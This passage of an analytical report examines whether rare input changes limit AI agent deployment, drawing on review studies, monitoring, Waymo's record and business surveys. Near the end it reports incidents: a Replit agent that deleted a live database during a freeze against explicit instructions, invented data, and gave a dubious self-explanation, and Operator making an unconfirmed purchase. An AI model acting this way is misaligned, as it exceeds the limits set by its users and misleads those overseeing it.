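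The exact review rates are less certain than they look because many systems used only a few confidence levels, so their thresholds could move only in large steps. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the same accuracy as MiniMax-M3 and better-ranked confidence, but its review rate was 62 percent, compared with 34 percent for MiniMax-M3, because its nearest available threshold overshot the target.

More importantly, nobody reviewed the cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that clinicians would be right 90 percent of the time. If clinicians were right only 75 percent of the time, Sonnet 5 would still meet the target with its chosen threshold, but GPT-5.4 would not. If they were right 90 percent of the time, no amount of review could bring any of these systems above 90 percent reliability, let alone the 99.9 percent that some unsupervised jobs require.

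### Do reviewers catch rare errors?

Reviewers can be very effective when errors are common. *For the record* (2026), a review of speech technology in healthcare, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in automatically transcribed notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent.

Reviewers often do worse when a draft looks finished. In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, physicians checking AI-drafted replies to patients missed an average of two-thirds of the drafts that contained errors. At that rate, review would lower a 0.7 percent error rate only to about 0.47 percent.

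A wrong suggestion can also mislead an expert who would otherwise have been right. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 percent. Errors were common in this experiment, so it may understate the problem for a system that is almost always right.

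Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a reason why people check less as errors become rarer. Suppose that finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, fixing it takes 10, and a missed error costs 600 minutes of later work. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85 percent of drafts contain an error:

5 / (600 − 10) ≈ 0.85%

Above that rate, a reviewer who minimizes total time checks just long enough to bring the share of drafts that go out with an error down to 0.85 percent, however good the model is.

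| Drafts with an error | Time spent checking each draft | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 50 seconds | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

In this model, cutting the error rate from 10 to 1 percent saves the reviewer time but leaves the customer with as many errors as before. Lijo tested part of the idea on AI reviewers, not people. The AI reviewer let no wrong figures through when it was told the true error rate. When it was told that errors were ten times rarer, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs.

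The company could have reviewers check every draft, but the time needed to find each error rises quickly as errors become rarer. If one draft in 1,000 contains an error, each review takes two minutes and reviewers catch a third of errors, finding one error takes about 100 hours. Making answers easier to check, for example by linking each figure to its source, reduces review time and the number of missed errors.

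### Limiting the damage

A company can also accept that some errors will get through and reduce what each one costs. In the earlier example, a success is worth $5 and a failure costs $5,000. If the company limits the agent to refunds of $50, and this also caps the loss from any mistake at $50, the break-even error rate rises from 0.1 percent to 5/55, or about 9 percent. A model with an error rate between those two figures becomes worth deploying without any improvement to the model itself.

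This protection works on unfamiliar inputs and against attackers, because the limit doesn't depend on the model's judgment. But it rules out the most valuable work, since an agent that can't make large payments can't run a company's accounts. It also doesn't prevent all harm. An agent that can only read files can still give someone bad advice, and small losses can add up if an agent repeats the same mistake across thousands of accounts.

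Operators can give an agent broader permissions if its actions are reversible and someone notices errors in time. Software can restore a deleted file from a backup, but nobody can undo the disclosure of a private email to a stranger. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough to recover from 35 of the 95 failed runs they examined. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

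Restoring the agent can cause new errors. If it has already made a payment, it may pay again after being restored to an earlier state. Ordinary software prevents this by giving each request a fixed identifier, so the payment service can ignore duplicates. An agent writes its request from scratch each time, so the second version may not match the first. The company therefore needs a record of completed actions outside the agent's memory.

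### Monitoring for changed inputs

Monitoring software compares current requests with earlier ones and tracks signs of trouble such as complaints, low confidence or failed tool calls. It can reveal covariate shift, such as a sudden increase in messages in Hausa. But if a refund rule changes while customers keep sending the same messages, the inputs look normal even though answers based on the old rule are now wrong. To catch this, someone has to compare a sample of answers with the current rules.

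Sampling takes longer to find rare failures than common ones. Suppose a company handles 100,000 requests a day and checks 200 of them at random. If a new problem spoils 5 percent of answers, the company will almost certainly see it on the first day. If the problem spoils 0.1 percent, the company needs about 15 days to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. By then about 1,500 customers have received a bad answer.

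There is little evidence on how well monitoring works in practice. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. Of the 78 that presented a method or tool, 45 did not formally evaluate it and only nine tested it in live use. For generative AI, most of the evidence came from industry sources and vendors' claims.

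### What self-driving cars show

Self-driving cars are the best precedent for deploying a system before it can handle every situation. Their developers define an operating domain, which specifies the streets, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself, and they don't run the service outside it.

Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in 2020 in part of the Phoenix area that it had mapped in detail. It later added San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and began taking public passengers on freeways in late 2025. Waymo could sell rides before it had solved driving everywhere, but it had to test each new city separately because each was a distribution shift.

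Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver through September 2025. Waymo reports roughly 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than it estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Even this distance is too short to establish the rate of fatal crashes. US roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, and by the 3/n rule, 127 million miles without a death would show only that the rate was below about 2.4 per 100 million miles.

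Rare events still cause failures inside the operating domain. In October 2023, a robotaxi from Waymo's rival Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over, which was meant to be a safe response to a crash. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

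In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff. So many cars sent requests at the same time that some were stuck in the street waiting for a reply. Staff who can handle occasional, unrelated problems can be overwhelmed when one change affects every car. The same could happen to staff who review an AI assistant's uncertain answers.

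### Why language is harder to fence off

A car can use its position and a map to check whether a street is inside its operating domain. No comparable instrument shows whether a message resembles the requests that developers tested. A company can restrict an assistant to questions about subscriptions, but software has to identify which messages qualify, and customers can phrase them in many ways. A single message might ask for a refund, quote an old contract and mention that the account holder has died.

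Stopping is often safer for a language model than for a car. A model that declines to answer a billing question does little harm, whereas a car that stops on a freeway can cause a crash. This advantage disappears when a patient needs urgent advice or when an agent stops halfway through moving a company's records.

The closest match to a mapped city is a product with fixed inputs, such as software that reads one supplier's invoices. A program can check that the layout is familiar, that every field is present and that the amounts add up, then send any invoice that fails to a person. The company can add one supplier at a time, with staff checking every invoice from a new supplier until the error rate is low enough. A general-purpose assistant has no fixed set of inputs to expand, because its main attraction is that people can ask it anything.

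## What holds back deployment in practice?

If weak robustness keeps language models out of many jobs, we would expect teams that run them to complain about it and organizations that don't use them to give it as a reason. Surveys can check both predictions, but they mostly record what people worry about. A problem people worry about is a binding constraint only if fixing it would let the model do more of the work.

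### What teams that run agents report

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. They focused on 86 surveyed systems already in production or pilot use. The interviewed teams used agents for work such as preparing insurance approvals, answering staff questions and diagnosing software outages.

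Of the 29 people with deployed systems who ranked their challenges, 11 (38 percent) put "core technical performance" first, compared with 17 percent for compliance and user trust and 3 percent for transparency and governance. Because so few people answered this optional question, the true share for technical performance could be anywhere from about 23 to 56 percent.

The category is also too broad to support the robustness thesis. It combines reliability and robustness with scalability, response times and limits on computing power. Adapting to changes in data and tasks is closer to distribution shift, but it falls under "data and model integrity", and defending against manipulation falls under "system integration and validation". Someone whose main problem was changed inputs could have chosen any of the three categories.

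Of 60 deployed systems, 68 percent run at most about ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47 percent run fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams fix the sequence of tasks in advance, and six let their agents read information but not change anything. About half of the surveyed systems serve the company's own employees. Interviewees said they often start with internal users because mistakes do less harm and experts are nearby.

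Pan and colleagues conclude that teams give up capability in order to keep control. But interviewees also attributed the limits on agents' steps to the complexity of the problems and response times, so teams would not necessarily let a more robust agent work alone for longer.

Three reliability problems recurred in the interviews. Seven teams lacked tests that covered their work and relied on experts while they built some. Five saw more mistakes as tasks became more complex, especially when the agent had to combine different kinds of data. Five had to limit what the agent did because of older systems and their security and compliance rules. The first problem is mainly a lack of evidence about how well the agent works, the second looks like a limit on its ability, and the third would remain even if the model made no mistakes.

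Changed conditions did cause trouble when suppliers released new models. Teams had fitted their prompts and tests to one model's behavior, so a newer model could break the agent's workflow even if it was more capable. One team kept old models running alongside new ones for this reason. The users' requests stayed the same, but the product as a whole was not robust to the change of model.

The study covers only systems that reached users, and many respondents came from the researchers' professional networks. It shows how successful teams cope with unreliability but not what stopped projects that never launched.

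### Worries among users and managers

Unreliability also worries individual users. A version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries in December 2025 for Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. Unreliability was the most common concern, raised by 26.7 percent, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3 percent. This category included made-up facts, fake citations and the work of checking answers. People could raise several concerns, and Claude also sorted their answers into categories.

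The people in the study were all using AI despite their concerns, and 81 percent said it had already taken a step toward what they wanted from it. The study therefore supports the claim that errors bother people, but provides little evidence about whether errors prevent use. It also doesn't separate errors on unusual requests from errors on ordinary ones.

Managers who decide what agents may do without approval can offer more direct evidence of what holds back deployment. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on an August 2026 survey by the news site VentureBeat. Of the 140 respondents, 16 percent worked at organizations with no autonomous agents. Among the rest, 32 percent already let certain low-risk agents change live systems based on automated tests alone, and 24 percent were building toward it. The combined share of these two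 groups fell from 75 percent in July to 56 percent in August, while the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 percent.

Both surveys drew on self-selected readers and panel members, and the August group contained more people with the final say over purchases. Trust also fell among those decision-makers, from 88 to 61 percent. However, reported use of OpenAI's testing tools almost doubled in the same month, from 31 to 59 percent. Such a large change in one month suggests that the two groups differed in other ways, so the fall in trust is uncertain too.

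Of the respondents whose organizations test agents or other language-model features before release, 61 percent said at least one had passed and then, within the past year, caused a failure that customers saw. Distribution shift between testing and actual use could explain these failures, but so could weak tests or chance. The figure also depends on how many features each organization releases. If a company released 20 features in a year and each had a 5 percent chance of such a failure, it would have a 64 percent chance of at least one.

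### Why most businesses don't use AI more

Official surveys have much larger samples and include businesses that don't use AI. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 117,000 responses to a US Census Bureau survey with a response rate of around 10 percent. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the figure to 32 percent, because large firms use AI more.

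Measured adoption rates depend heavily on the survey question. The Federal Reserve (2026) cites a review of 16 surveys whose estimates for mid-2024 ranged from about 5 to 40 percent. *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, found that about 70 percent of some 6,000 firms used AI to some degree in December 2025, but only 7 percent used it significantly.

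The table compares the reasons firms gave for not using AI, or not using it more. The British figures come from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Adoption Research* (2026), which covered 3,500 businesses in early 2025, and the Canadian figures come from Statistics Canada. The American figures come from Smith's *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses*. Smith notes that the state's results closely track national ones.

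| Reason | Euro area | UK | Canada | North Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No use for it | 16% | 71% | 78% | 63% |
| Lack of skills or knowledge | 25% | 60% | 11% | 22% |
| Privacy, security or ethics | 19% | 22% | 8% | 22% |
| Cost | 9% | 23% | Not given | 7% |
| Distrust of results, or immature technology | 13% | Not listed | 8% | Not given |

The columns are not directly comparable. The Canadian and North Carolina figures cover only firms with no plans to use AI, whereas the euro-area figures include firms that already use it moderately. The euro-area shares also add up to about 100 percent once incompatible systems are included, which suggests that each firm gave one main reason. All four surveys cover AI in general, not just language models.

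Even so, distrust is never the leading reason. This is evidence against robustness being the main constraint on adoption across the economy, but weaker evidence than the table suggests. The British results have no category for inaccurate output. Firms that have never tried AI can't know how often it would fail them, and those that see no use for it may not have looked for one. A British retailer told interviewers it was hard to picture what AI would do in a shop.

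Distrust matters more where firms know the technology better. Among euro-area firms in information technology and research, 23 percent cited distrust of AI's results, while 11 percent said AI was not useful. As other firms gain experience, they may also worry less about finding a use and more about errors. Even then, "distrust" could refer to mistakes of any kind.

### Where the 95 percent failure rate comes from

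The often-repeated claim that 95 percent of companies' AI pilots fail comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from Project NANDA at MIT. The researchers, who describe their findings as preliminary, reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed representatives of 52 organizations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences.

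Redmond Channel Partner's *MIT Finds Only 1 in 20 AI Investments Translate into ROI* (2025) quotes the MIT report's original claim that 5 percent of integrated pilots are "extracting millions in value" while most have no measurable effect on profit and loss. A pilot can work well and still have no such effect, particularly if it is small or only a few months old. Fortune (2025) instead describes the 5 percent as pilots that achieved rapid revenue growth, and gives different sample sizes from those in the MIT report.

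The 5 percent is also the last of three shares in Rossman Partners' summary, *State of AI Report by MIT*: 60 percent of organizations evaluated specialized AI systems, 20 percent piloted one and 5 percent put one into production. If all three shares refer to the same organizations, one in four of those that ran a pilot put the system into production. Most of the other 95 percent never ran a pilot. More than 80 percent of organizations piloted general tools such as ChatGPT, and about 40 percent deployed them, roughly half of those that ran a pilot.

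The sample is too small to give a precise failure rate. If the percentages refer to the 52 organizations interviewed, 5 percent is about three of them.

Virtualization Review (2025) reports that Challapally and colleagues attribute the failures to companies not fitting AI into their work and to tools that don't adapt to that work, rather than to the quality of the models. Project NANDA develops technology for agents that can learn and work together, so it has an interest in that explanation. The report is therefore weak evidence that organizational change is the main constraint, and it provides no evidence that changed inputs caused the pilots to fail.

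### Missing context, law and cost

A model can be robust and still lack the information it needs for a job. In the British survey, 29 percent of businesses said AI projects were too complex or difficult to integrate and scale, and 21 percent cited missing or unstructured data. Incompatible software or hardware was the main obstacle for 19 percent of euro-area firms and 23 percent of large ones.

Poor data and weak robustness can cause the same failure. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta et al., 2026) describes a test in which a customer of a simulated computer-parts shop asks about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which the shop's database spells "VortexLabs". Three models searched for the customer's spelling, found nothing and reported that the shop didn't stock the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as a possible error and tried other searches. The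 shop could fix this failure by cleaning up its database or by using a model that handles the extra space, so neither the data nor the model is the only obstacle.

Legal uncertainty is a stronger alternative explanation for not deploying AI among firms that have seriously considered it. The Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it* reports that Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asked such firms in 2025 why they didn't use AI. Seventy percent cited a lack of expertise, 54 percent unclear legal consequences and 53 percent worries about breaching data protection. Only 18 percent said AI was not useful.

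Some of this legal worry is probably fear of liability for costly mistakes, and better robustness might ease that fear. But robustness would not help a company that cannot lawfully send customers' records to an outside supplier.

Of the possible barriers to deployment, cost has the least supporting evidence. The teams Pan and colleagues interviewed said running a model cost almost nothing compared with paying the experts whose time it saved. In Britain, 27 percent of businesses using AI reported spending nothing on it in 2024. Both findings leave out much of the cost of checking the output.

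### Tasks that models still fail on average

Lack of ability also remains a serious candidate for the binding constraint. Ritchie and colleagues at the data company Surge AI tested models in a simulated shop on 150 tasks written by people with customer-support experience. The best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40 percent of them in December 2025.

Weaker models often put the wrong information into a search or skipped a necessary step. When stronger models failed, it was mostly because they missed an obvious inference. In one task, GPT-5 had to pick out support tickets that were really about returns. In one ticket, a parent asked for a refund because a child had ordered something without permission, and mentioned that the package had arrived. GPT-5 didn't count this as a return, although the customer already had the item.

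Messages like that one are not especially rare, and a shop could easily include them in its tests. If GPT-5 failed on them repeatedly, the problem would be low average accuracy. Ritchie and colleagues don't report repeated runs, so some of the failures may be due to chance. The results suggest that many agents in 2025 still failed at ordinary work too often for rare inputs to be their main problem, though models released since then have probably improved.

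### Use that spreads despite errors

Many uses, most clearly coding assistants, have grown without anyone first fixing the rare failures. Pan and colleagues point out that code is unusually easy to check, because a computer can compile it and run tests within minutes. But a team whose agent handles insurance approvals may learn of a mistake only after losing money or delaying a patient's approval.

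Most businesses that use AI keep people involved. Among the US firms that Bonney and colleagues studied, 66 percent of those whose workers used AI used it only to help with tasks, not to replace tasks or create new ones. In Britain, 84 percent of businesses using AI said people gave at least some input or checked its output, and most interviewed firms said concerns about trust had not stopped or delayed their use of AI. Only 7 percent of the British businesses using AI had agents, so these answers provide little evidence about unsupervised work.

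Employees sometimes adopt language models before their employer does. A second article in Fortune (2025) about *The GenAI Divide* reports that 40 percent of companies had bought subscriptions to language models, while staff at more than 90 percent regularly used personal AI tools for work. The second figure is uncertain because it comes from the same small sample. If it is even roughly right, some companies that seem slow to adopt language models have only been slow to buy them.

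Personal agents are a harder test for the robustness thesis because they act on real accounts, often for people with no technical staff to supervise them. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for the company's Muse agent within a month and a half, CNA reported in October 2026. In December, Fortune reported that OpenAI had opened its Dots agents to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects.

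These launches show that companies will release agents with known weaknesses to the public, but they don't show what tasks people trust them with. Someone who uses an agent only to plan dinners adds as much to the number of accounts as someone who lets it pay bills.

### Did changed inputs cause the best-known incidents?

In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a company that sells AI tools for building software, deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin. Nolan (2025) reports that the agent did this during a freeze on changes, despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. Replit later recovered the data, according to the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

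The agent's record looks more like a general failure to follow instructions than a reaction to one rare input. Tom's Hardware reports that it had made unauthorized changes, overwritten code and invented data earlier in the project. When asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had panicked when database queries came back empty. If so, the unexpected results might have pushed it into a situation it was never trained for. But a model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence, because the model can produce a plausible story without access to the real cause.

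To find out whether the empty query results led the agent to delete the database, Replit would have to restore the project to its state just before the deletion and run the agent many times, with and without those results. Whatever the cause, an agent without access to the live database could not have deleted it.

Rabanser and colleagues also cite an unauthorized purchase by OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, and illegal business advice from a New York City government chatbot. They present both systems as agents that seemed capable in internal assessments and then failed in use. Distribution shift would produce this pattern, but so would testing too few ordinary cases. Answering questions about business rules was the New York chatbot's normal job, so its errors may reflect low accuracy or missing legal information. Operator's single purchase without the user's confirmation could have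 been a chance failure.

Accounts of these incidents don't include how many similar tasks went well, and newspapers are more likely to cover dramatic failures than common ones. The incidents show that unreliable agents can do real damage, but not that changed inputs are the usual cause.

### The likeliest constraint for each type of use

The answer differs by type of use. The ratings in the table are judgments based on the surveys, tests and interviews.

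| Type of use | Likeliest binding constraint | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted work | Finding a use and having the skills for it | Moderate |
| Unattended, low-stakes work | Connecting agents to data and existing systems | Weak |
| Unattended, high-stakes work | Reliability and proof of it | Moderate for reliability, weak for shift as the main cause |
| Long projects | Missing ability, often together with missing context | Moderate |

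The evidence on assisted work comes from thousands of firms in several countries, but it relies on the firms' own explanations. Many people already get value from models that make mistakes, so greater robustness would probably expand assisted use less than training and better examples would. Software and research firms may be an exception, because many of them distrust AI's results.

Rare failures seldom rule a model out for unattended, low-stakes work, and some organizations already let low-risk agents change live systems without review. The remaining obstacle is probably giving agents access to the right records and software, but no survey in this section reports on this kind of use separately.

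The robustness thesis is most plausible for high-stakes work without supervision. Teams whose agents serve outside customers often require a person to approve critical steps, which suggests that they don't yet trust the agents to act alone. But no study has measured how many of an agent's failures in this kind of work came from changed inputs, chance or missing ability. Even a perfectly reliable agent could not act alone where the law requires a person to decide.

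Long projects require judgment and background knowledge that current agents often lack, and most failures on tasks near the limit of what agents can do are probably due to missing ability. A company could distinguish these failures from those caused by missing context by giving the agent the documents and past conversations an employee would have, then seeing which failures remain.
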